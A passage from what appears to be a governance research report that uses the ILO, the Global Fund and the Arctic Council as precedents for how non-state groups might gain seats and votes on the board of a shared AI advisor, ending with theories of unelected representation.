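Belarus and Myanmar both belong to the ILO, so their independent unions at least had a seat to contest. Workers in a country outside the ILO have no seat, because under the ILO's Constitution only member states send delegates to the International Labour Conference, including the employer and worker delegates. The ILO has 187 members and the United Nations has 193, so at least six UN member states have no worker delegate at the conference.

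A seat can instead represent people who share something, such as an illness, wherever they live. The Global Fund's communities seat is the clearest example.

### Seats that belong to a state

A government that leaves the ILO takes its country's employers and workers out too. It must give two years' notice, but the ILO's constitution doesn't require it to consult them. The treaties it has ratified continue to bind it for the period each one sets, so workers may keep some legal protection after they lose their delegate.

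Any association of workers or employers can use the complaints procedure to report that a member is breaking a treaty it has ratified. The Constitution doesn't say that the association must come from a member country, so a union in a non-member country could complain about how a member treats migrant workers. But nobody can use the procedure against a country that never joined.

International federations of unions and employers do not fully fill the gap, although nothing in the Constitution stops them from recruiting in non-member countries. The ILO may consult them, but consultation carries no vote. When the Governing Body sets the Conference's agenda, it must consider suggestions from governments, the national organisations that agree on delegates, and public international organisations, but it need not consider the federations' suggestions. A federation also needs members in a country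 before it can speak for workers there, and it probably has none where the government allows no independent unions.

The 28 employer and worker seats on the Governing Body may be more open, because the Constitution sets no nationality requirement for them. Under that wording, worker delegates could elect a union leader from a non-member country, but doing so would use one of the workers' 14 seats. Every voter comes from a member country, so workers from other countries would depend on the voters' goodwill.

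### A seat that depends on a condition

The Global Fund has no member states, so the nearest equivalent to a non-member is a country that can't receive its grants. The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) don't mention nationality or residence in their requirements for the communities seat, but eligibility for the two NGO seats depends on where the NGO comes from.

The constituency recruits on the same basis. In its call for members, the Communities Delegation (2024) sought people with experience of the three diseases, along with women, young people and members of "key populations", the Fund's term for groups at particular risk, such as people who inject drugs, sex workers and men who have sex with men. The delegation now has up to forty members from around the world, according to EECA Platform's *Call for membership to the Communities Delegation* (2026).

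The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *DCNGO Delegation Call for Members 2024-2026* (2024) describes a delegation whose leaders all live and work in developing countries that receive grants. If a country lost its grants, an NGO worker there might no longer be able to lead the delegation, but someone with HIV could still hold the communities seat.

People with a qualifying illness can still find it hard to join the communities delegation, because it works in English and applicants need a government that will let them join an international network. The Global Fund's *Eligibility List 2026* (2026) includes North Korea for all three diseases. Tuberculosis patients there belong to the constituency by definition, but it seems unlikely that one of them could serve on the delegation.

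### Money for NGOs in countries that can't get grants

The Fund can also pay for work in some countries that its normal rules exclude. Under those rules, high-income countries get no grants, and most upper-middle-income countries can get HIV grants only if they are on a list of aid recipients kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The list leaves out members of the European Union and the G8, whatever their income.

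Paragraph 9b of the eligibility policy, which the board of the Global Fund (2024) approved that November, contains an exception that used to be called the "NGO rule". It lets the Fund finance NGOs directly for work on HIV, but not tuberculosis or malaria, if a country meets these conditions:

- It has an upper-middle income but is not on the OECD list.
- HIV prevalence is at least 1% nationally, or at least 5% in a key population.
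- There are barriers to funding services for key populations, such as laws that seriously restrict those services.

The Fund's staff decide whether the barriers exist, and the government may not directly receive any of the money. Paragraph 9b lets money reach people in a country that would otherwise get nothing, whereas Thailand could already receive grants when direct applications bypassed its government to help drug users in 2003.

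A government could have defeated such a rule by not collecting data on drug users, since nobody could then show that 5% of them had HIV. Aidspan, a watchdog that followed the Fund, quoted an adviser to the board's civil society members as saying that they had pressed for the Fund to use figures from UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, in such cases. The 2024 policy includes this safeguard.

### The Russian grants

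Few countries have qualified. By 2018 only Russia had, according to EECA Platform's *The sustainability of the results of the last Global Fund HIV grant*. Bulgaria met the other conditions in 2016 and 2017 but failed the test of political barriers, according to the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *TBEC case study on the impact of Global Fund transition*.

The amounts and dates below come from the Global Fund's published grant records, *Improving access to HIV prevention, treatment, and care services for key populations* and *Cascade*. Both recipients are Russian NGOs.

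| Recipient | Period | Amount paid | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Health Institute | July 2015 to December 2017 | About $10.4 million | 17,901 people who inject drugs in 2017, about 6% of the estimated total |
| Humanitarian Action | July 2021 to June 2024 | About $12.4 million | 3,661 men who have sex with men tested for HIV in 2022, about 2% |
| Humanitarian Action | July 2024 to June 2027 | About $6.8 million by mid-October 2026, from a budget of $8.5 million | 4,489 men who have sex with men tested in the year to June 2026, about 2.4% |

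NGOs and affected communities designed and ran the first of these programmes without government involvement, according to *Russia may struggle to sustain results* (Varentsov, 2022). Varentsov sat on the civil society committee that oversaw the grant in place of the usual national committee. The grant paid for 17 projects for people who inject drugs, five for men who have sex with men and five for sex workers. It also paid for legal help.

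The programme beat its main targets, but it was small for the size of the epidemic. Surveys in seven Russian cities found that between 48% and 75% of people who inject drugs had HIV. According to the grant's baseline, prevention programmes reached 57,633 of them in 2013, more than three times as many as in 2017.

The next grant began three and a half years after the first one ended. EECA Platform reported that in the meantime the Russian committee wrote to members of the Fund's board, asking them to support a new allocation. So people in Russia had someone on the board to lobby even when their country was receiving nothing. The letters may not be why Russia got the new grant, though, because by 2019 it had again met the conditions on income and disease, according to the Eurasian Harm Reduction Association's *Joint Civil Society Statement on Russia* (2019).

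The money is due to stop again. In January 2026 the Fund listed Russia as a high-income country, so paragraph 9b no longer applies, and the Fund's rules allow no transitional grant after June 2027. A rise in average income can end the help even if the laws that justified it stay the same. If an AI advisor's board gave people in excluded countries a right to ask questions, a similar income limit could cut them off for reasons unrelated to how their government treats them.

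### Indigenous peoples on the Arctic Council

Some groups live in several countries and have organised across borders. The Arctic Council, a forum that the eight Arctic states founded in 1996, includes six Indigenous organisations as "Permanent Participants". They are the Aleut International Association, the Arctic Athabaskan Council, the Gwich'in Council International, the Inuit Circumpolar Council, the Saami Council and RAIPON, which represents Indigenous peoples of the Russian North. Together they represent more than 650,000 people in seven of the eight states, according to *Co-constituting the Arctic Council* (Barnes, 2026). The eighth state, Iceland, has no Indigenous peoples.

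Permanent Participants can attend and contribute to every meeting, and the states must fully consult them on decisions, but they have no vote. Barnes says they have an informal veto, presumably because governments that work by consensus don't like to override them. The Inuit and Saami organisations have proposed equal status with the states, without success.

The Inuit Circumpolar Council speaks for about 180,000 people in Alaska, Canada, Greenland and the Russian region of Chukotka, according to DDRN's *Comparison of Permanent Participants* (2026). If Russia left the Arctic Council, the Inuit council could in principle still speak for the Inuit of Chukotka. This is untested because all eight Arctic states are members, so the organisations have so far represented people only in member countries.

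Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed how much the Arctic Council's Permanent Participants depend on the states. The other seven governments paused the Council's work, and the Permanent Participants had no vote to stop them. Contact continued in writing until the working groups restarted online in 2024, but all six Indigenous organisations, including the Russian one, met in person in October 2023, according to High North News' *Arctic Circle Assembly 2025* (2025). Governments were slower to repair their ties, and political-level talks with Moscow were still suspended in February 2026, according to Eye on the Arctic's *With cooperation under strain, Canada joins partners* (2026).

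RAIPON's seat is more troubling, because the organisation publicly supported the invasion. Exiled Indigenous activists told Council officials in 2022 that RAIPON had lost its legitimacy. One of them, Dmitri Berezhkov, says in Eye on the Arctic's *Call for Arctic Council to include Russian Indigenous groups in exile* that the Council doesn't invite them to take part in its work. The activists are in much the same position as Myanmar's exiled unions, except that RAIPON still has its seat. The Inuit of Chukotka have another organisation to speak for them, but a people who live only in Russia may not.

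### Refugees and stateless people

The ILO, the Global Fund and the Arctic Council do not reserve seats for refugees or stateless people. At the ILO they count, at least on paper, as workers of the country where they work, because its Constitution refers to organisations representing a country's "workpeople" rather than its citizens. In practice, a national union would have to recruit them first.

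The ILO does allow a member that handles a territory's foreign relations to bring extra advisers to the Conference on the territory's behalf. But the member appoints them, and like other advisers they normally have no vote.

The Global Fund's *Constituencies* lists 20 voting constituencies, and none of them is for refugees either. A refugee with HIV could still hold the communities seat because of the illness, although getting to a meeting without a passport would be difficult. The Fund's rules on grants are less tied to statehood than the ILO's rules on delegates. Its 2026 eligibility list has entries for Palestine and Kosovo, which are not full members of the United Nations. A joint application from several countries can include ineligible ones, as long as at least 51% of the countries qualify.

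### Who would carry out the decisions?

A government could object that a seat representing people in a non-member country would achieve nothing. ILO members at least have to consider each new treaty, and local unions can campaign for ratification. A non-member government has no obligations to the organisation, so a board could vote in favour of that country's people and nothing might change for them at home.

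The Russian grants are a partial answer, because NGOs there carried out the Fund's decisions without the state. In the year to June 2026, 79% of people newly diagnosed with HIV in the areas covered by the current grant started treatment (521 of 657), compared with 63% in 2022. But the NGOs can't change Russian law, and they can work only as long as the government tolerates them.

That tolerance is uncertain. OVD-Info's *"Humanitarian Action" Foundation* reports that the authorities put Humanitarian Action on their register of "foreign agents" six months before its first grant began and took it off in September 2022. The Moscow Times' *Russia Labels Elton John AIDS Foundation Undesirable Organization* (2025) reports that prosecutors gave that label to the British charity, which funds HIV treatment, in April 2025. They could presumably give the Global Fund the same label, although its payments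 to Humanitarian Action continued into October 2026. The grant's conditions also require the NGO to protect personal data only as far as the applicable law allows, which matters to someone who could go to prison for using drugs.

For an AI advisor, the objection would apply to some decisions more than others. The board could refuse to identify strike organisers in a non-member country without needing anyone there to act. A published answer about a new drug could also reach patients there, but they would still need someone to make and deliver the drug. Letting a banned union there ask its own questions would be riskier, because the government could block the connection or arrest the people using it.

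A seat can speak for people in non-member countries only if both its holder and the people who choose the holder can come from those countries. The Global Fund's communities seat allows this. The ILO's Conference seats don't, and its Governing Body seats leave the choice to delegates from member states. Under Forethought's plan, members decide which countries lose all AI-related trade. A patients' seat like the Global Fund's would let someone from one of those countries take part in the decision. The board would have to let patients' groups choose that person themselves, because requiring candidates to be nominated by a member country would exclude the same people again.

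## Do votes give non-state groups real influence?

A seat can give a group influence in at least four ways. The group may put a subject on the agenda, change the wording of a decision, cast the votes that settle it, or move money to people who wouldn't otherwise have received it. A group can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a patients' group might rewrite half a policy without ever winning a vote, and a union might vote at every meeting but only on subjects that governments chose.

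At the ILO, employers and workers used the first three against each other in a dispute over the right to strike, which began in earnest in 1989 and reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 2023.

### A treaty that doesn't mention strikes

Convention No. 87, which the ILO adopted in 1948, protects the right of workers and employers to form organisations. Article 3 lets those organisations arrange their own "activities" and "programmes". The convention doesn't mention strikes, and ILO bodies only gradually came to interpret it as covering them.

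In its 2026 opinion on the dispute, the ICJ traced how ILO bodies came to interpret Convention No. 87 as covering the right to strike. In 1952 the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association called that right an essential part of trade union rights, but didn't tie it to the convention. In 1959 the Committee of Experts, a group of independent lawyers who check whether countries keep to the treaties they have ratified, suggested that a ban on strikes might breach the convention. By 1992 the experts had concluded that article 3 of the convention includes the right to strike.

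Employers had objected occasionally since 1953, and so had others. The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023), a background paper for the Governing Body, quotes an East German official who complained in 1986 that the experts were offering a personal interpretation. The employers' sustained challenge began at the 1989 Conference. *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?* (La Hovary, 2015) connects it with the end of the Cold War, because fear of communism had been one of the employers' main reasons for supporting labour treaties. The timing doesn't quite fit, since the Conference met in June, five months before the Berlin Wall fell, but the end of the Cold War may explain why the objections grew stronger afterwards. La Hovary also points out that courts and other bodies outside the ILO were citing the experts' findings more often, so employers had more to lose from an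 unfavourable one.

### How employers stopped a committee in 2012

Each June, a Conference committee of governments, employers and workers picks some of the worst cases from the experts' report and questions the governments concerned. In 2012 the employers demanded a disclaimer stating that the report was not "an agreed or determinative text", and would accept no case involving the right to strike without it. The workers refused to negotiate on those terms, so the two groups never agreed on a list of cases and the committee examined none. According to La Hovary, it had examined cases since 1927.

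The employers did this without winning a vote. The committee can vote, as it did over Belarus in 2025, and governments and workers could perhaps have imposed a list together. But employers and workers normally settle the list between them, and the committee prefers consensus, so the employers could block the list by refusing to agree. As a result, the committee also did not hear workers' complaints that had nothing to do with strikes.

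The refusal had lasting effects. The committee has not addressed the right to strike in its conclusions on Convention No. 87 since then. In 2013 it agreed to state in the relevant conclusions that employers did not accept that the convention contained such a right. In 2014 the experts also began writing shorter public observations and sending governments more "direct requests", which are harder to find and which the committee doesn't discuss. Workers called this self-censorship, while employers welcomed it.

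La Hovary sees a deliberate attempt to weaken the system. That may be right, but the article's interviews seem to have been mainly with trade unionists and ILO staff, so its account of the employers' motives is largely second-hand. Some interviewees blamed a change of personnel. The employers' spokesperson on the committee until 2011, a labour relations specialist at Coca-Cola, had looked for compromises, and they thought the lawyer who took over was much less interested in doing so.

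In 2015, unions and employers reached an understanding that recognised a right to take industrial action, and governments explicitly recognised a right to strike linked to Convention No. 87, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Unions & employer groups reach agreement on right to strike at ILO*, which gives the unions' side. Unions and employers still disagreed about whether the convention itself protected strikes. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that there was no clear majority at the time for taking the question to a court.

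### Workers force the question

The ILO's Constitution sends disputes about the meaning of its treaties to the ICJ. On 12 July 2023 the head of the workers' group asked the Governing Body to use that procedure at its next session. By September, 36 governments had joined the request by letter.

Employers wanted the matter to go through the screening group, a small committee drawn from all three groups that agrees on changes to the agenda. They also asked for a March 2024 discussion of ways to settle the dispute inside the ILO. ITUC (2023), the international trade union confederation, accused them of trying to block the request "without any legal basis". The ILO's secretariat advised that the screening group couldn't delay a step that the Constitution provides for.

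The workers had another way to get their debate. Under the Governing Body's rules, the chair must call a special meeting if 16 government members, 12 employers or 12 workers ask for one in writing. On 9 August all 14 worker members signed a letter asking for a meeting if the leaders of the three groups couldn't agree. The Governing Body had held only three special meetings before, the last in 1970, and the chair had called each one voluntarily.

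The workers' seats gave them the right to a debate without first persuading a majority. Governments might have secured the referral without the workers. The European Union, among others, had urged one that March, and 19 government members later voted for it, three more than they would have needed to call a meeting. But governments had been able to request a referral for decades, and none had pushed one through.

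Employers had the same right, and on 12 September all 14 of their members used it to ask for a special meeting about a protocol (an addition to the treaty) that would set the scope and limits of the right to strike.

The workers brought the subject to the table but had less control over the wording. In their original request, they also wanted to ask the Court whether the Committee of Experts had the authority to find a right to strike in Convention No. 87 and to specify its limits. A group of governments including Brazil, South Africa, the United States and the members of the European Union proposed a resolution without that question (ILO, 2023). The Governing Body adopted the governments' version, which was limited to whether the convention protects the right to strike. The governments may have thought that a narrower question would win more votes.

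### What the workers' votes changed

The ILO's Governing Body passed the resolution on 10 November 2023 by 33 votes to 21, with 2 abstentions, according to the ICJ's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2023), which reproduces the ILO's request. The Confederation of Trade Unions of Armenia's *ILO* reports that all 14 workers and 19 governments voted in favour, all 14 employers and 7 governments voted against, and 2 governments abstained.

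The employers and workers cancelled each other out, so governments alone would have reached the same result with the same 12-vote margin. But the result would have been different if only one of the two groups had held votes:

| Who has a vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, employers and workers (the actual vote) | 33 | 21 | Passes |
| Governments only | 19 | 7 | Passes |
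| Governments and employers | 19 | 21 | Fails |
| Governments and workers | 33 | 7 | Passes |

The table assumes that governments would have voted the same way regardless of who else took part, which is doubtful, since unions and employers lobby them. Still, the third row shows a risk in board design. The workers' votes mattered because the employers had votes. If AI companies sat on an advisor's board and nobody with opposing interests did, the companies could defeat a proposal that most governments supported.

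When employers and workers oppose each other as blocs, the government majority decides. In one such vote, six of the 19 governments would have had to switch sides to produce a tie. When the two groups agree, as they did over Belarus in 2025, they need only one government to reach a majority. The ILO's non-state votes are therefore most powerful on matters where employers and workers want the same thing, though most people probably imagine the groups needing a vote for other matters.

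The Geneva Observer's *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule* lists China, Russia, Eswatini, Uganda, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria as the governments that sided with the employers against the referral. The employers had their own reasons for opposing it, but at least two of these allies, China and Russia, severely restrict strikes. Wolters Kluwer's list of states that argued the employers' side in court includes none of the seven. Costa Rica did argue that side, although it had co-sponsored the resolution, so supporting the referral didn't always mean supporting the workers' position.

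### The employers' case

The employers had a reasonable legal argument. The treaty doesn't mention strikes, and employers said the drafting record showed that the omission was deliberate. They also argued that nobody had authorized the Committee of Experts to issue binding interpretations. The experts had nevertheless built up what the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) called a "minutely-detailed strike law" and, by the IOE's count, had found fault with national restrictions in 90 to 98% of the cases they examined.

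Employers also made an argument about democracy. In IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, published after the vote, they acknowledge a right to strike but say that the Conference, with its 748 delegates, should set its scope and limits. They objected to a "forced vote" that handed the question to outsiders. Unlike judges, employers and unions can bargain over details such as which essential services should be exempt from strikes.

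Part of this is hard to reconcile with employers' earlier statements. In 1989 a Swedish employer told the Conference that only the ICJ could give authoritative interpretations, and the employers' group made the same argument against the experts in 2013. By 2022 the group's spokesperson doubted that the Court could settle the matter. Employers could accept the Court's authority and still want to negotiate first, but the negotiations had been going on for years, and while they failed, the employers kept the concession they had won in 2012. The IOE statement also describes the referral as being about whether the experts' guidance was the ILO's only legitimate guidance on strikes, but the Governing Body had removed the question about the experts from the resolution before voting on it.

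### What the Court decided

The ILO asked the Court to let employers' and workers' organisations take part directly. At the hearings in October 2025, the ITUC and the IOE spoke straight after the ILO's legal adviser and before any of the 18 states that addressed the judges. Neither organisation had a vote, but both could argue their case fully.

One participant asked the Court not to answer, arguing that a ruling would endanger dialogue between employers and workers. The judges replied that the ILO had already tried other means and that they couldn't speculate about the effects of their opinion.

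On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The majority reasoned that strikes can count as "activities" of a workers' organisation in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nothing in the treaty excludes them. They drew support from two UN human rights treaties that almost every party to Convention No. 87 has joined. According to Vogt's *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87*, they found the drafting history inconclusive.

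Some participants had asked the Court to give that history extra weight because employers and workers had helped draft the convention. The Court declined and applied the same rules of interpretation it uses for other treaties. This limits what a non-state group can gain by helping to write a text, since even if employers did manage to keep strikes out of the convention in 1948, that didn't protect them in 2026.

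The dissenters took the employers' textual argument seriously. Judge Peter Tomka wrote that the treaty protects the formation and internal running of organisations, not particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion human rights advocacy, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*.

### After the opinion

The opinion isn't binding, and the Court left open what the right to strike covers and how governments may limit it, which was much of what employers had wanted to negotiate. CEBRI's *O direito de greve*, an analysis from a Brazilian think tank, notes that the Conference could still write a separate convention on strikes. The IOE had already promised to keep asking for a negotiated solution whatever the Court decided.

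Vogt, a lawyer at the labour rights organisation Solidarity Center, considers the opinion a clear victory for the Committee of Experts because the Court wrote that it could give "great weight" to the findings of the ILO's supervisory bodies. That will help unions in national courts. But the Court refused to answer the question about the experts' authority because the Governing Body had dropped it, so Vogt goes further than the judges when he writes that they comprehensively rejected the claim that the experts had exceeded their mandate.

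The 2026 Conference opened soon after the opinion, and employers didn't block everything as they had in 2012. The special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar, for example, went ahead in June. UN Geneva reported that the ILO expected its Governing Body to discuss further steps that November.

How much this helps a worker who wants to strike depends on governments. In a union survey cited by Wolters Kluwer, 131 countries, or 87% of those surveyed, restricted or banned strikes in 2025. By then, most ILO members had ratified Convention No. 87, and the ILO's experts had been telling them for decades that it covered strikes.

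### Losing votes and winning anyway

Other votes at the ILO confirm that employers can't stop a measure just by opposing it. In 1951 the Conference adopted the treaty on equal pay for men and women despite 33 votes against, 31 of them from employers, and 171 countries had ratified it by 2015. In 2006 the Conference adopted a Recommendation on employment relationships, although employers cast all 94 votes against it.

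Employers did better before a text reached the final vote. In the late 1990s they fought a proposed treaty on contract labour with what they called "implacable opposition", and the proposal failed. They could also get their own subjects discussed. In 2012 they started the ILO's discussions on bringing informal businesses into the formal economy, which led to a Recommendation in 2015.

A measure that passes over employers' objections may still achieve little. Few countries ratified the ILO's 1990s treaties on part-time work and home work, which most employers opposed. La Hovary thinks the controversial subjects explain the low ratification better than the ILO's structure does, but the two are hard to separate, since employers who lose a vote at the ILO can then lobby their own governments against ratification.

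Repeated defeats may also have contributed to the deadlock of 2012. People La Hovary interviewed said the employers' group had lost credibility with its members by failing to block measures they disliked. A group in that position has reason to look for another part of the organisation where its refusal has more effect. The employers had this in the committee that needed their agreement to a list of cases.

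### Influence over money at the Global Fund

Governments kept most of the control over money at the ILO, so its non-state groups have little say over it. The Global Fund is a better place to look for influence over money, because most of its board's work is dividing it.

The Global Fund's three civil society and community members plausibly won at least one change to a policy's text. The 2024 eligibility policy lets the Fund use UNAIDS figures where a government collects no data on people who use drugs. But the evidence that these members brought about the change comes from their own adviser, and the Fund's staff or some donors may have wanted it too.

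Drug users in Thailand received their 2003 grant more because of the rule on direct applications than because of anyone's vote. But someone has to get such a rule adopted and keep it in place, and a board seat helps with that.

The board has faced a funding shortage since 2025. Its February 2026 decision to fund special investments without American support is weak evidence of civil society's influence, because other donors and developing countries also wanted the money. The three members could help decide how to divide the Fund's money, but they couldn't make anyone pledge the $5.3 billion it still needed to reach its $18 billion target.

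When the shortage affected their own work, civil society and other constituencies objected to the new limits on delegation size and got them changed, but not removed.

### Seats without a vote

UNAIDS is a useful comparison with the Global Fund because both work on HIV/AIDS. NGOs sit on both boards and can suggest subjects or changes of wording, but they can't vote at UNAIDS, so governments can ignore them there without losing any votes. At the Global Fund, a developing country that wants to pass a disputed motion has to consider that three civil society members and one other member of its voting group could block it.

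The ILO also has non-voting groups. About 150 international NGOs were on its special list of observers in 2015, and 462 representatives of such organisations attended its Conference in 2014, many from bodies allied to workers or employers. Some of these groups gain real influence without a vote. Domestic workers, for example, lobbied delegates in Geneva and got a treaty, although they had to work through unions that had votes.

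Numbers like these measure access, which is much easier to count than influence. Surveys can miss influence too. The survey in Forethought's overview of international organisations found that staff saw bodies with non-state access as more legitimate, but even a well-attended body can look legitimate without changing any decisions in response to the people it admits, which is a fair definition of tokenism.

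A vote doesn't fully protect a group from tokenism, but the group can withhold it. At the ILO, employers and workers can also use their votes to keep other groups out. In 2013 the ILO's Director-General raised the possibility of working more closely with NGOs and directly with companies. Employers objected, telling the ILO that how it dealt with their members' companies was a matter for the employers' side. Workers were open to a larger role for NGOs, but on conditions they didn't specify. The proposal on companies moved forward only after the ILO's offices for employers and workers got more control over it.

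There are decent reasons for caution, since NGOs are numerous, some don't last long, and choosing among them would be difficult. But the two groups also had an interest in remaining the only non-governmental voters. The first groups to win seats on an AI advisor's board could treat later groups the same way.

### Why consensus hides influence

The ILO's Governing Body and the Global Fund's board both try to agree without voting. Recorded votes are therefore unusual, and researchers learn from them mostly about disputes in which agreement failed.

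Vote counts can miss influence, as in the ILO's right-to-strike dispute. In 2012 the employers changed the ILO's work for years without a vote. In 2023 the workers' group cast 14 votes on the winning side, but the result would be the same even if both non-state groups' votes were removed. Measuring influence by counting votes would therefore overlook the employers' success entirely and understate what the workers achieved.

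Interviews can fill some of the gap, but people overstate their own part in a success and are often vague about a defeat. Documents help if they show a text before and after a group asked for a change, which is how we can tell that the workers lost their question about the experts. Even then, a group may get the wording it wanted because a powerful government happened to agree. Some influence leaves no trace, because a government that expects a fight may never make the proposal.

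### Deadlock

The usual objection to giving more groups a veto is that they will use it, and in 2012 one group did stop a whole committee over one disputed subject. Governments also block international bodies without outside groups, however, so the outcome is best compared with what governments would have done by themselves. They would probably have moved faster in this dispute, because there would have been no employers' group to refuse a list of cases in 2012, and a large majority of the governments that voted in 2023 wanted an answer. But without a workers' group, there might have been far less pressure to examine those cases, or to protect strikes in the first place.

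The ILO had a way to resolve its dispute because its Constitution provided for a court, and because 14 people could insist on a debate about using it. But the Governing Body asked for an urgent opinion and waited two and a half years. An AI advisor's board couldn't leave a dispute over whether to keep the system running open for that long, because the system would be either running or switched off in the meantime, and one side would already have what it wanted.

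## What entitles an unelected representative to speak for others?

No public election gave employers the power they used to stop an ILO committee in 2012, or gave charities and patient groups their votes at the Global Fund. Critics of seats for such groups think only governments should have this kind of power. Others think a group outside government can earn it, and some would rather give it to ordinary people picked at random.

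A hypothetical case makes these answers easier to compare. Suppose a dictatorship sits on the board of a shared AI advisor, and its agriculture ministry wants to ask the system which land to clear for export plantations. Two million small farmers work that land. An NGO with an office in Geneva says it speaks for them and asks the board to refuse the question. Farmers who admit to supporting the NGO risk arrest, and those who disown it may do so out of fear of the police, so the board can learn little by asking farmers whether they support it.

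### The case for governments only

One view is that only governments should have votes, and an NGO that wants something should persuade one of them. A government can commit its country to an agreement, and it has a parliament and a police force to carry the agreement out. If it breaks the agreement, other governments know whom to blame. It also has the same formal standing as every other government, rich or poor. An NGO has none of these attributes, and usually only its staff, trustees and members had any part in choosing its leaders.

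The best-known complaint about NGOs is that nobody elected them. In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", the anti-poverty charity, and described such groups as "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* quotes similar criticism, including Rabkin's remark that NGOs "never have to face voters". *The Economist* also doubted that the activists were helping the poor, because higher labour standards might drive factories out of poor countries and debt relief might delay economic reform. If the activists were wrong, poor people would be harmed and couldn't vote Oxfam out.

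But *The Economist* claimed only that governments answer to voters "at least in the West". The dictatorship in the invented case does not answer to voters, so its mandate from the farmers is no better than the NGO's. The power to bind a country also matters less on an advisor's board than in a treaty negotiation, because the board can refuse a question without anyone's cooperation. Governments would also be unequal on some boards. Under Forethought's plan, votes are allocated by equity, and the United States has 52% of it.

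The point about responsibility is harder to answer. If the board released an answer that helped someone build a weapon, other countries could impose sanctions on the governments that voted for it, but they could do little to an NGO that did the same except take away its seat.

### Africa's two votes at the Global Fund

The states-only argument is more persuasive when poorer countries make it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how Western governments and companies largely shape the rules for AI, while most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have little part in writing them. Those countries also have their own priorities. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for instance, treats electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of local knowledge as major risks. A government that has only just gained a say in the rules may reasonably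 suspect that extra seats for NGOs will go to organisations from London and Washington.

This question is in dispute at the Global Fund, where African Constituencies, which speaks for the African governments on the board, is asking for at least one more voting seat. The 46 countries now share two, one for 22 countries in eastern and southern Africa and one for 24 in western and central Africa. These countries have 70% of the world's people with HIV and 96% of its malaria cases, and they receive more than 70% of the Fund's money. They hold a fifth of the implementer group's votes and a tenth of the whole board's.

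One member of the Fund's board has to speak for 22 states that share a single vote, including South Africa and South Sudan. When the board discusses how to shape the market for medicines, South Africa wants help to make its own HIV drugs. South Sudan has no real drug industry, and only UN agencies have managed its grants, so it wants the Fund to trust its health ministry. Government seats on a small board can therefore also leave people far removed from their representative, and states that share a vote lose their formal equality.

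Critics of the demand reply that Africans are better heard through the civil society and communities seats. African Constituencies rejects this on the ground that NGOs complement governments but can't represent whole countries or make their laws. That seems right. Also, staff of an American foundation, a Malaysian council and an international trans rights group hold those seats, so it would be odd to count these organisations as Africa's voice.

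The two kinds of seat would compete, however, only if the board insisted on keeping the implementer group at ten. Another region or an NGO would then have to give up a seat to make room for a third African member, and if an NGO did, the two remaining civil society members would need two allies to block a motion. If the board added a seat instead, the three civil society members would still need only one ally, as would the three African members.

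A third seat would give African countries fairer representation, but it would not help people whose own government mistreats them, such as the farmers.

### Saward: a claim that people can reject

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) gives the standard account, in which representing people means acting in their interest and being responsive to them. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin takes the people and their interests as given. A politician has to describe the voters before speaking for them, and any description is selective. In the 2005 British election, for example, the Conservative leader Michael Howard described the public as deeply worried about immigration, but many of them didn't accept that description.

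Saward treats representation as a claim that someone makes and an audience accepts, rejects or disputes. Politicians make such claims in elections, but unions, charities and rock stars make them too. Any of these claims can be disputed, including an elected politician's.

In the invented case, the NGO's director presents the NGO as the voice of farmers who want to keep their land. This is the director's portrayal of the farmers, and the two million real people probably include some who would take compensation and move to a city. Distinguishing the portrayal from the real farmers helps a board, because it can then ask how the NGO knows that they want to stay.

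The farmers should be able to ask the question themselves. Saward calls this "reading back" a claim: "who are you to tell me what I want?" People who can't do this risk losing their voice to the person who speaks for them, and their absence may start to look normal. But a claim can also help them, because once a speaker has drawn attention to a group, its members have an identity they can later use to object.

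Saward's 2006 article describes how claims work without specifying which are legitimate. In *Making Representations*, Saward summarises a later answer: a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it "under certain conditions". Those conditions presumably include the freedom to say no, which the farmers don't have. But the ministry also claims to speak for the farmers, and its claim fails for the same reason. Both claims are unconfirmed, so Saward's test gives the board no reason to prefer the ministry's.

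### Montanaro: who gives the permission?

Another political theorist, Laura Montanaro, starts from the principle that people should have some say in collective decisions that might affect them. Electoral districts and national borders leave many of those people out. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* argues that the democratic value of unelected speakers lies in finding and mobilising them.

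To judge speakers, Montanaro separates the people they claim to represent from the people who can authorise them and hold them to account. The musician Bono claims to speak for Africans on AIDS, debt and trade, but the people who can approve or object are the 7 million members of ONE, the campaign group he co-founded. If most of those members are not the Africans he claims to speak for, the relationship starts to look paternalistic. He may still achieve something for those Africans, such as the G8's commitment to double funding for African countries to fight poverty and disease, but not in a recognisably democratic way.

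Montanaro has two tests. The people a speaker claims to represent should be the ones who authorise it, and the speaker's work should have good effects on them and on democracy more widely, including for people outside the group.

The farmers' NGO fails the test of authorisation, because its permission comes from donors and perhaps some exiles. Montanaro accepts that people may benefit from a representative they can't authorise, but calls for particular caution in such cases. The test of effects is only partly easier to apply. Satellite pictures would show the board whether the farmers kept their land, but not whether the farmers were glad or whether families in the city paid more for food as a result.

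Montanaro also holds that someone becomes a representative when the relevant decision-makers treat them as one, whether or not they deserve it. If the board gave the NGO a seat, the board would be making it the farmers' representative and would share the blame for a bad choice.

### Macdonald: control without elections

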